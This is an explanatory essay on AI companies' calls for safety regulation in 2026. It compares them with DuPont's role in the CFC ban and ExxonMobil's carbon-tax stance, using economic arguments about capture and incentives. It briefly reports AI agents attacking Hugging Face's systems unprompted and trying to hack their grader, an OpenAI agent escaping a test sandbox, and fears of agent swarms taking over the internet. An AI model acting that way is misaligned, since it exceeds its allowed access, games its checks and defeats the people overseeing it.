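The first of two general arguments for the partnership view is that companies have knowledge regulators need. A regulator who wants to ban a chemical needs to know which substitutes work, how toxic they are and how soon factories can produce them. In a position statement on CFCs, Joseph Glas, director of DuPont's Freon division, promised to give the EPA the company's assessment of technically viable substitutes. A regulator of frontier AI has a similar problem, because the developers run the tests, see the failures first and employ many of the people who know how to fix them.

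The second argument concerns competition. Imagine two AI companies that could each delay a model by three months for extra safety tests. A company that delays alone loses $2 billion in sales to its rival. If both delay, neither loses customers, but each gives up $200 million in postponed income. Each delay also lowers the risk of an accident that would discredit the whole industry, a benefit worth $300 million to each company.

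| | Rival delays | Rival does not delay |
|---|---|---|
| Company delays | gains $400 million | loses $1.7 billion |
| Company does not delay | gains $2.3 billion | no change |

Whatever its rival does, the company earns more by skipping the tests, so without a law neither company delays to run them. Yet both would be $400 million better off if a law made them both do so. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company in this position can sincerely ask for a law while declining to do what the law would require. For the same reason, the law must cover every serious competitor. DuPont worried about European producers, just as American AI companies worry about Chinese ones.

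Maxwell and Briscoe also argue that firms in the same industry often stand to gain or lose different amounts from a regulation. Environmentalists can find allies among the likely winners, forming what Maxwell and Briscoe call coalitions of "the green and the greedy". A government doesn't need to persuade an entire industry, and it may not need to care much about firms' motives.

### What AI companies asked for in 2026

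Until mid-2026 Anthropic mainly supported disclosure laws, such as those in California, New York and Illinois. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules. He proposed regulating the most powerful models like airplanes. Qualified outsiders would test them for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research, and the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei acknowledged that regulators often lack the information they need, and gave this as one reason Anthropic had started by supporting disclosure.

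OpenAI took a similar step on September 9. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on the company's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements on the few laboratories that develop the most capable models. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills awaiting the governor's signature. It had earlier declined to endorse some of them and said recent jumps in AI capabilities had changed its position.

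Three days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". This idea, known as pacing, means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, but not halting training. Amodei gave two reasons for the change of mind. The first was that since the summer, AI systems had become much more useful for building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement that could produce results faster than people can understand them. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their work.

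The plan had three steps. First, each frontier AI company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

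Amodei presented this as part of a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as performance. A second essay, published on November 30, explains how the race is supposed to work. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they rejected, which then become "much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. The evidence is Amodei's own experience, so the strength of the effect is hard to judge. A practice that attracts recruits may also cost a company less money than one that keeps a profitable model off the market.

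Other chief executives responded to the September essay within hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer of the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the "need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Musk's support was the most surprising because he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. David Sacks, a former Trump official, suggested the companies might simply be seeking regulatory capture.

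### Five principles and a shared limit

The statements of November 30 were more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law, which Stanton (2026) described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
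2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models. The government could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
3. Every frontier AI company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.
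5. The law would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei argued that voluntary action could not be enough, because a single careless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him on two questions that usually matter to companies. He said that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

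These proposals differ from the position of the Global Climate Coalition, which welcomed climate policy only if it required nothing of its members. A government with the second power could stop Anthropic from selling its main product. The company has also already accepted some delays. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones, and it postponed the training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. These steps are much smaller than the ones it wants the law to require, as one would expect if the competition argument is right.

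OpenAI's proposal is less complete. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may surpass humans. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, identified two principles in the proposal. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

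OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The calculation uses the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of the logarithms of those probabilities)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. Lower scores are better. The measure is convenient because developers can calculate it for any model on the same text. But later training can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without improving its perplexity, so a limit on the score alone could miss a dangerous change.

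As Constantin noted, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. These details distinguish a binding rule from a statement of intent. However, OpenAI said that it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September after an agent broke out of a restricted test environment, and that the pause put it at a real disadvantage against competitors.

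Other leaders spoke in more general terms that week. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation". Yet VandeHei and Allen (2026) observed in *AI leaders beg* that there had been no new laws in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay, only a voluntary accord at the White House. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The companies agree that they should be regulated, but they have not united behind a particular bill, unlike DuPont and its competitors, which eventually backed a particular treaty.

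### The objection that the proposals are too weak

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, welcomed much of Amodei's plan. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supported the risk assessments, the mandatory testing, the embedded evaluators and the government's power to block models. The group objected that the plan would gain too little time.

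It used a model of AI progress to estimate the delays. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check about how quickly AI speeds up its own development.

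The deeper disagreement is about how long the safety problem will take to solve. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects a solution to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. On that view, a slowdown in the United States alone cannot last long enough, so an agreement with China is essential. The group would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits.

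Mowshowitz criticised the race to the top itself. A company has to stay near the front for its example to have much influence, but staying there pushes its competitors to develop AI faster. Amodei admits this tension but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. Mowshowitz thinks the safety practices at the "top" are still far from adequate. If he is right, the strategy's safety benefits don't justify the faster development.

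Even if the first AI law is too weak, governments could strengthen it later, as they did with the ozone treaty. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition when the EPA wanted ten, and the Montreal Protocol at first required only half of the cut that environmentalists were seeking. Governments strengthened it within three years because the science became clearer and substitutes arrived. But if the AI Futures Project is right about the speed of AI progress, governments may not have three years to strengthen an AI law.

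### How far DuPont's example reaches

DuPont shows that a company can move from fighting regulation to helping it work, and that its help can be valuable even if it expects to profit. But DuPont took twelve years to make that change, and for most of that time it used its knowledge to argue for delay. Governments might have waited much longer if they had relied on it to volunteer, since it lost interest in substitutes as soon as the threat of regulation faded.

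AI companies have asked for binding rules much earlier in the life of their industry, and some did so before any federal law was close. But by September 2026 the threat of legislation had grown. Legislators were pressing the House speaker to stay in session and act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. DuPont made a similar calculation in 1986, and its support for regulation was still useful. The greater worry is that AI companies will support regulation less if the political pressure eases.

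Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that the experience of the Montreal Protocol would carry over even to climate change. A few producers gained from the end of CFCs, while the costs were spread thinly across many users. Limits on carbon, by contrast, concentrate costs on powerful industries and spread the benefits widely. How well the comparison applies to AI depends on whether a safer model can be as profitable as a less safe one.

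DuPont kept lobbying for its own interests after it became a partner. It planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, related chemicals that do less damage to the ozone layer. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs in 1990, a company spokesman told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready. Congress limited HCFCs anyway and taxed the extra profits that producers would make as CFCs became scarce. Meanwhile, electronics companies replaced the most profitable of DuPont's remaining CFCs with water-based cleaning, or redesigned production so that circuit boards needed no cleaning.

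## The view that corporate support for regulation is itself the danger

A company can gain from the rules it asks for, as DuPont expected to when it backed limits on CFCs. Some critics of the AI industry therefore worry more about its support for regulation than about its opposition. Legislators distrust a company that fights a law, but they may let one that supports it help write it. The company could then shape the law to burden its competitors most. It might also win credit for endorsing a law that never passes, or for warning about one danger while legislators neglect another.

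### Why an industry might want rules

The economist George Stigler set out the general theory in 1971. Governments can forbid or require things and take or give money, so every industry has a reason to try to use those powers for its own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, two scholars of regulation, describe Stigler's idea as a market in which firms acquire regulation from the government, partly to keep new competitors out.

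ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication on competition, explains that firms usually beat consumers in this market because a small group of producers can organise more easily. If a rule makes 100 million customers pay five companies an extra $1 billion a year, each company gains an average of $200 million and has good reason to hire lobbyists to defend the rule. Each customer loses $10, hardly enough to justify writing to a legislator.

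Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers used many trucks, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. But his conclusion that industries generally acquire their regulation and benefit from it went further than this evidence. A retrospective in ProMarket lists that overclaim first among the article's weaknesses.

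Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman has defended a milder version, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. A rule can make people healthier or safer and still favour large firms. For example, the United States requires drug companies to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large companies can afford the trials more easily than small ones. The banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the cost of complying led many small banks to leave the business.

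Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how laws of this kind win public support. Firms have wanted protective rules for centuries. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* gives the example of London weavers who obtained a clause in Magna Carta regulating all cloth woven in the kingdom. The title refers to American bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* explains that Baptists supported the bans because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. Only the Baptists could have won the argument in public. In a 1999 passage quoted in Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014), Yandle argued that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it.

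Yandle and a co-author argued that a coalition of this sort supported the Kyoto Protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Environmental groups made the moral case, while some companies and countries sought an advantage over their rivals. One of the companies was Enron, the Texas energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. It sold natural gas, which releases about half as much carbon dioxide as coal when burned for power. It had also bought a wind turbine business and hoped to trade emissions permits as it already traded gas and electricity. Its chairman, Kenneth Lay, pressed the Clinton administration to support limits on emissions, and an Enron employee wrote from Kyoto in December 1997 that the agreement would be good for the company's share price.

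Enron's motives don't show that the treaty was bad. Replacing coal with gas does cut emissions from power stations, and a treaty that cuts emissions has to reward somebody for selling cleaner energy. The danger lies in how the rules are written, because a company like Enron would want rules that favoured gas and generated plenty of trading, even if another design would have cut emissions more cheaply.

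### Rules that large companies can afford

Many safety rules have a fixed cost, which is about the same for a large company as for a small one. For example, an AI law could require every developer to pay for a $20 million audit each year.

| Company's yearly revenue | Audit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1 percent |
| $500 million | 4 percent |
| $40 million | 50 percent |

The cost of the audit would probably force the smallest company to close or stop training its own models, but it would barely affect the largest, which might recover the money through new sales. If a quarter of its additional sales is profit, it needs $80 million of them to cover the audit, which equals the combined revenue of two companies of the smallest size.

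David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has made this argument repeatedly. When Amodei proposed a federal safety law in November, Sacks called the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", according to VandeHei and Allen, and said they would not work for the many small models that businesses build for their own use. In August he had compared a federal AI regulator to the DMV, the notoriously slow state offices that license American drivers. In his view, models would wait in long queues for approval while China raced ahead (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

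The conservative columnist Timothy Carney (2026) goes further in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that big business has no need to capture the regulations because it is their "father". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that industry could steer the work of AI safety advocates, who play the role of Yandle's Baptists, to its own advantage.

Some evidence from technology law suggests that the cost problem is real. *Law Proofing the Future* cites several studies of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's 2018 privacy law. In one, Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of the apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Some of the lost apps may have been careless with people's data, so the loss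 may not have been entirely bad, but the law applied to small developers as well as large ones.

An AI law can exempt small developers, as Anthropic's proposals do. The framework it published in June would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), by developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The company with $40 million in revenue in the example above would pay nothing unless its research spending passed the $1 billion threshold. Amodei wrote on X in August that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and help their smaller competitors.

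Sacks objects that the first of these thresholds is already out of date. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that leading models now take about 10²⁷ operations to train, a hundred times the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed limit also covers more companies each year. In October, Sacks said that some ideas in a draft bill by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

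This is a narrower complaint than the charge of regulatory capture. If the problem is where the threshold is set, legislators can raise it or let a regulator update it every year. The revenue and spending test already protects most start-ups, so Sacks's objection would be much stronger if the final law left that test out. Broader exemptions for small developers leave more risk unregulated, though. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

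Limits on the pace of AI development raise a different competition problem, because the company asking for them may be in the lead. Dave Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when it called for a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but doesn't think the industry should set its own limits.

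Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on how the law works. Suppose a challenger is six months behind. If a law halves everyone's speed, the challenger needs a year to reach the leader's current level, and by then the leader will have advanced further. If the law restricts only the most capable models, the challenger can keep its speed and catch up. In the August post, Amodei said Anthropic prefers the second design and acknowledged that it would hurt the leading companies' business. A law that slowed every company equally would give more reason to take Karpf's suspicion seriously.

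Even a law that helps the largest companies may be worth having. Kahn compares AI with restaurants. Big chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than family restaurants do, and they have more influence over politicians. But San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and diners are better off with the rules than without them. The comparison makes AI look more competitive than it is, since opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model and the AI industry has few leading companies to begin with. Still, a law should be judged against what would happen without it. The limits on CFCs, for example, protected the ozone layer even though they raised DuPont's expected profits.

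### Support for laws that never pass

A company can also support a law because it expects the law to fail. The best-known example is ExxonMobil, whose chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said in January 2009 that a carbon tax would be better than tradable emissions permits. Congress was then preparing the Waxman-Markey bill, which relied on permits, so the company was supporting climate policy while opposing the version most likely to pass.

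In 2017 ExxonMobil became a founding member of the Climate Leadership Council, a group that proposed a tax of $40 per ton of carbon dioxide and payments to citizens from the revenue. The original plan would also have benefited the oil industry by repealing much of the existing regulation of carbon emissions and protecting companies from lawsuits over their past emissions. The council dropped the legal protection in 2019. ExxonMobil pledged $1 million over two years to campaign for the tax, a very small sum for a company of its size.

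In May 2021 Unearthed, the investigative journalism unit of Greenpeace UK, secretly recorded a video call with Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington who believed he was speaking to recruiters. McCoy said that a carbon tax was not going to happen and that supporting one gave the company a useful talking point. After Britain's Channel 4 News showed the recording, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, apologised and said McCoy's comments did not represent the company's position. The Climate Leadership Council suspended ExxonMobil's membership that August.

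McCoy's remarks in a supposed job interview don't prove what ExxonMobil wanted. He had a reason to sound shrewd, and Greenpeace had a reason to choose the most damaging parts of the conversation. A company can also sincerely support a policy it thinks will fail. But the remarks fit the company's behaviour. It endorsed a tax for twelve years without getting close to paying one, and meanwhile it could answer criticism of its lobbying by pointing to the endorsement.

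AI companies could do something similar by asking for ambitious federal legislation from a Congress that passes little of it. A company gives up almost nothing by calling for a law that has no chance of passing, and doing so can make it look responsible to customers and recruits and may help it raise money. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), the Associated Press suggested that both companies had political and financial reasons to present themselves as cautious, since they were preparing to go public. A spokesperson for Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years.

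### Future catastrophe and present harm

Critics on the left often make a different charge, that AI companies talk about a distant catastrophe to distract from harm they are already doing. Kayser-Bril, of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, traces this tactic to March 2023, when Elon Musk and other executives signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on new language models. None of them stopped developing AI. At the time, the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were mainly discussing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes.

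That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May, then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had adopted. Kayser-Bril says that a few months later von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. On this account, the warnings made present problems seem small and the companies seem like the only ones able to control their machines.

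Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar criticism in September 2026. She told the Associated Press that the renewed focus on human extinction was pushing aside dangers that AI already poses. Her main example was military AI, which armed forces use to kill people. The AP report also listed data centres' environmental damage, mass surveillance and hacking incidents among the subjects that the companies might prefer to avoid.

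The sequence of events in 2023 fits Kayser-Bril's account but doesn't prove it. European governments had their own reasons to weaken the AI Act, including the hope of building up domestic AI companies. Some of the warnings are also older than the laws they supposedly derailed. Amodei began working on AI risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed and five years before the Commission proposed the Act.

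Hacking by AI agents does not fit well into a division between future and present harm. The press report lists it among the problems that talk of catastrophe hides, but Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face as one of two main reasons for slowing down. The argument that such talk is a distraction is more convincing for harms that the companies rarely mention in their proposals, such as surveillance and military use.

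A company's position on other laws is a better test than the subject of its speeches of whether it warns of catastrophe to distract from present harm. A company that wanted such warnings to protect it from rules on present harm would ask for a federal safety law that also stopped states from regulating everything else. As written, Anthropic's June framework would instead leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection.

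### Costly acts

In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), Sacks proposes a simple test of sincerity by asking why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission. The idea is sound, because an act that requires sacrifice usually reveals more than a statement does.

Suppose one company values the lower risk from delaying a model at $300 million, while another doesn't care about safety at all. Looking responsible is worth $100 million to either. Both will give speeches about safety, since a speech costs nothing. But if the delay costs $200 million, the first company comes out $200 million ahead by delaying and the second loses $100 million. Only the first will delay, so outsiders can tell which company cares about safety from the delay but not from the speeches.

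The test works poorly if a company would have to delay alone, because competition can stop even a company that cares about safety from doing so. Refusing is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, though a company that does delay alone gives fairly good evidence that it is sincere.

Some companies have done a little of this. OpenAI stopped parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Kahn reported in August that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. Anonymous sources put Anthropic's revenue at a yearly rate of $65 billion in August. If the new model would have raised that by a tenth, the delay would cost about $750 million in sales. The true cost is probably lower, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime.

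These delays may also have served the companies' own interests. OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing failure of control, and another could have brought lawsuits or a government ban. A delay is evidence of concern for the public only to the extent that it costs the company more than the company saves by avoiding such trouble.

In a newsletter about his article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf wrote that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's planned sale of shares to the public. The sale matters mainly because new shareholders may press the company to put growth ahead of caution; postponing it would not in itself make any model safer. Karpf also argues that outside monitoring, which Anthropic has accepted voluntarily, will achieve little unless the government can punish a company for what the monitors find. A company's willingness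 to accept such penalties is therefore more revealing than its willingness to be monitored.

### What a company asks for in private

In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft law that Anthropic had given to members of Congress, which let outsiders check whether the bill matched the company's public statements. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. AI companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also override some state laws.

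In June, Anthropic had publicly asked for power to block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". The draft is narrower because it requires the risk to be imminent. For instance, a regulator might have good evidence that a model would help someone build a weapon within two years but still be unable to show that the danger was imminent.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft put the June proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wants. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulates a bill to say what it is asking for. A weak first draft therefore lowers expectations for everyone who negotiates afterwards. That criticism is fair even if Anthropic meant well, because legislators usually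 weaken a bill further before they pass it. In November Amodei publicly asked for stronger powers than the draft contained. If Anthropic's lobbyists now ask Congress for those powers, the draft will look like an early compromise, but if they keep offering the October draft, the public proposals will look more like ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax.

The parts of a proposal that a company writes most carefully can also reveal its priorities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a framework that OpenAI published in June. It found that OpenAI had specified how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how risks would be measured or who would assess them. Overriding state laws helps companies immediately, while rules for measuring and assessing risks would restrain them. A company that put those rules first would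 accept state laws until a working federal system existed.

ExxonMobil never had to choose between its stated support for a carbon tax and its profits, because no such tax came close to passing. AI companies may face that choice if the new Congress takes up a federal safety law. A company that sincerely wants the law would keep supporting it once it had a real chance of passing, spend money lobbying for it, and accept amendments that raised its own costs but not those of its smaller rivals. A company that supported the law only for show would be more likely to claim, shortly before the vote, that the bill had serious flaws.

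## Whether AI companies face the incentives that oil companies faced

A company is more likely to keep supporting a safety law if obeying it costs little. Oil companies fought limits on carbon because the limits threatened the product that earned them most of their money. AI companies have more mixed incentives. A catastrophe caused by one of their models would hurt them too, and they can remove some dangers without losing sales. But they also face faster-moving competition than oil companies do, and they earn revenue from some of the harm they cause.

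### The damage in a barrel of oil

Burning oil releases carbon dioxide, however carefully a company runs its wells. Figures from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) give a rough idea of the cost. A barrel of crude oil contains enough carbon to produce 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) puts the damage from one more tonne emitted in 2026 at $215. That estimate includes harm to health, farming and property until the year 2300, and gives less weight to later harm, using a discount rate that starts at 2 percent a year.

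0.43 tonnes × $215 per tonne = about $92 per barrel

Brent crude, the main international benchmark, traded at $93.00 a barrel on December 4, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Oil inches up after more than 2% drop, investors eye Middle East* (2026). So the climate damage from a barrel is about as large as its price.

The close match is partly coincidence. The EPA's figures are in 2020 dollars, and if prices have risen by a quarter since then, the damage is about $116 in today's dollars. The choice of discount rate affects the estimate even more than inflation does.

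| Discount rate | Damage per tonne (2020 dollars) | Damage per barrel (2020 dollars) | Damage per barrel (today's dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | $133 | $57 | $71 |
| 2.0 percent | $215 | $92 | $116 |
| 1.5 percent | $365 | $157 | $196 |

The oil price also moves a lot. Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 2.07% to Settle at $96.57* (2026) gives a low of $58.92 in December 2025 and a high of $118.35 in March 2026. The middle estimate of $116 is nearly twice the low and about equal to the high.

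The EPA considered its estimates probably too low because they leave out, among other things, most damage from extreme weather. The Trump administration rejects such calculations altogether. In May 2025 the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) told federal agencies to limit their use of these calculations. According to the energy news service Argus Media, the office expected "few to none" of the agencies' decisions to need one.

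Suppose a barrel of oil costs $40 to produce and sells for $93, so the company earns $53. If the company also had to pay $116 for the damage each barrel causes, it would lose $63 per barrel at that price. It would have to charge $156 to break even, and many customers would stop buying before the price rose that far, so the company would sell much less oil.

### Selling a safer version

Harm from AI isn't proportional to sales. A model might answer a billion questions safely and then help one person build a weapon. In November Amodei argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers train a model, what safeguards they add, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If that is right, a company can remove much of the danger and still sell nearly the same product. DuPont had to develop new chemicals before it could give up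 CFCs, and an oil company's wells are little use for making solar power, but an AI company can build the safer model with the researchers and chips it already has and sell it to the same customers.

Customers also want some kinds of safety for themselves. A business won't pay for an AI agent that deletes its files, so a developer earns more by making its models follow instructions. A driver, by contrast, gets nothing extra from lower-carbon fuel. But customers have much less reason to pay to protect strangers. A programmer gains almost nothing from a safeguard against biological weapons, and it may block a biologist's legitimate questions.

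Some dangers are harder to separate from the product. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Customers can use that ability to repair software or to attack it. The developer can restrict access, but the danger comes from the same ability that customers pay for. The AI Futures Project expects that learning to control very capable models will take many years. If so, the only safe product for now may be a weaker one, and the developer would be in much the same position as an oil company.

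A company may decide not to make its product safer even when it can. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could explode when another car hit it from behind. Ford could have used a safer tank, but according to the paper, it calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall and kept selling the car. Legal scholars have disputed how much this calculation influenced Ford.

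### Which assets would lose value

Economists call property a stranded asset when a change in policy or technology makes it lose value earlier than its owner expected. Oil reserves are the standard example. A company with 6 billion barrels in the ground might expect a profit of $30 on each, or $180 billion in total. If climate policy leaves 2 billion barrels unsold and cuts the profit on the rest to $20, the reserves will earn only $80 billion, and the company can't use them for much else. Oil doesn't spoil in the ground, so each year without a climate law lets the company sell another year's worth at full profit. This helps explain why oil companies found delay so valuable.

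Chips and data centres would remain useful under most safety rules. A developer barred from releasing a new model can use the same chips to test it or to run older ones. Chips and data centres would become stranded assets only if a rule sharply reduced total computing. However, chips go out of date quickly, so a company with $40 billion of chips that last five years loses $2 billion for every three months they stand idle. Delay is therefore costly for an AI company, whereas an oil company has more to fear from a permanent limit.

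Chip suppliers have incentives closer to those of oil companies. Nvidia, the leading maker of advanced AI chips, earns more when developers buy more computing power, whether or not they use it carefully. A rule that slowed the growth of computing would hurt Nvidia much as falling demand for oil hurts a driller. Its market value is over $5 trillion, according to Resources.

AI developers' most vulnerable asset is the profit investors expect them to earn. Most major AI companies are not yet profitable, as Resources notes, but investors have bet hundreds of billions of dollars that they will be. If investors want a return of 15 percent a year, a $100 billion profit that arrives two years late is worth only about $76 billion at the original date. A law that slowed progress that much could therefore cut a company's value by about a quarter without closing any data centres. Axios reported in July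 that roughly 40 percent of the stock market depended on optimism about AI, so many ordinary savers would share the loss. AI companies therefore have potential allies against regulation well beyond their own industry.

### Who suffers, and when

Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere and warms the planet for centuries, so the people who sell oil suffer only a tiny part of the damage. Much of the damage also comes decades later, which further weakens their incentive to prevent it. A company that wants a 10 percent return on its investments would value a $1 billion loss fifty years from now at only $8.5 million today, compared with $751 million for the same loss three years from now.

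Catastrophic risks from AI are more like the second case. The Resources article contrasts climate change, whose greatest risks lie decades or centuries away, with forecasts of an AI catastrophe within several years. In September Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An executive who believes this expects to still be in office when the damage occurs, and possibly to face legal action over it.

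But being careful protects a company only from its own mistakes. If five companies each create a fifth of the risk, one that pays for enough precautions to eliminate its own share still faces the other 80 percent. Each would rather let the others pay, which economists call free-riding. The incentive to be careful also works only on people who take the forecasts seriously. Exxon's managers had projections from their own scientists, but AI executives who doubt the danger have no comparable projections.

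### Harm larger than the company

The risk of disaster also deters a company only up to a point, because it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion would earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model now instead of testing it for longer, but early release carries a 1 percent chance of $5 trillion in harm.

| | For the company | For society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from early release | $10 billion | $10 billion |
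| Loss if the disaster happens | $500 billion | $5 trillion |
| Average loss at a 1 percent risk | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Net result | gains $5 billion | loses $40 billion |

A company that cares only about profit releases the model, even though society would be $40 billion better off if it waited. The economist Steven Shavell described the general result in 1986 and called it the judgment-proof problem. People or firms that can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful. Making them liable for more doesn't help, since a court can't collect money they don't have. They also have little reason to buy full insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses they would never have to pay.

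The example can be written as two conditions:

the company gains from releasing if: profit > risk × value of the company

society gains if: profit > risk × total harm

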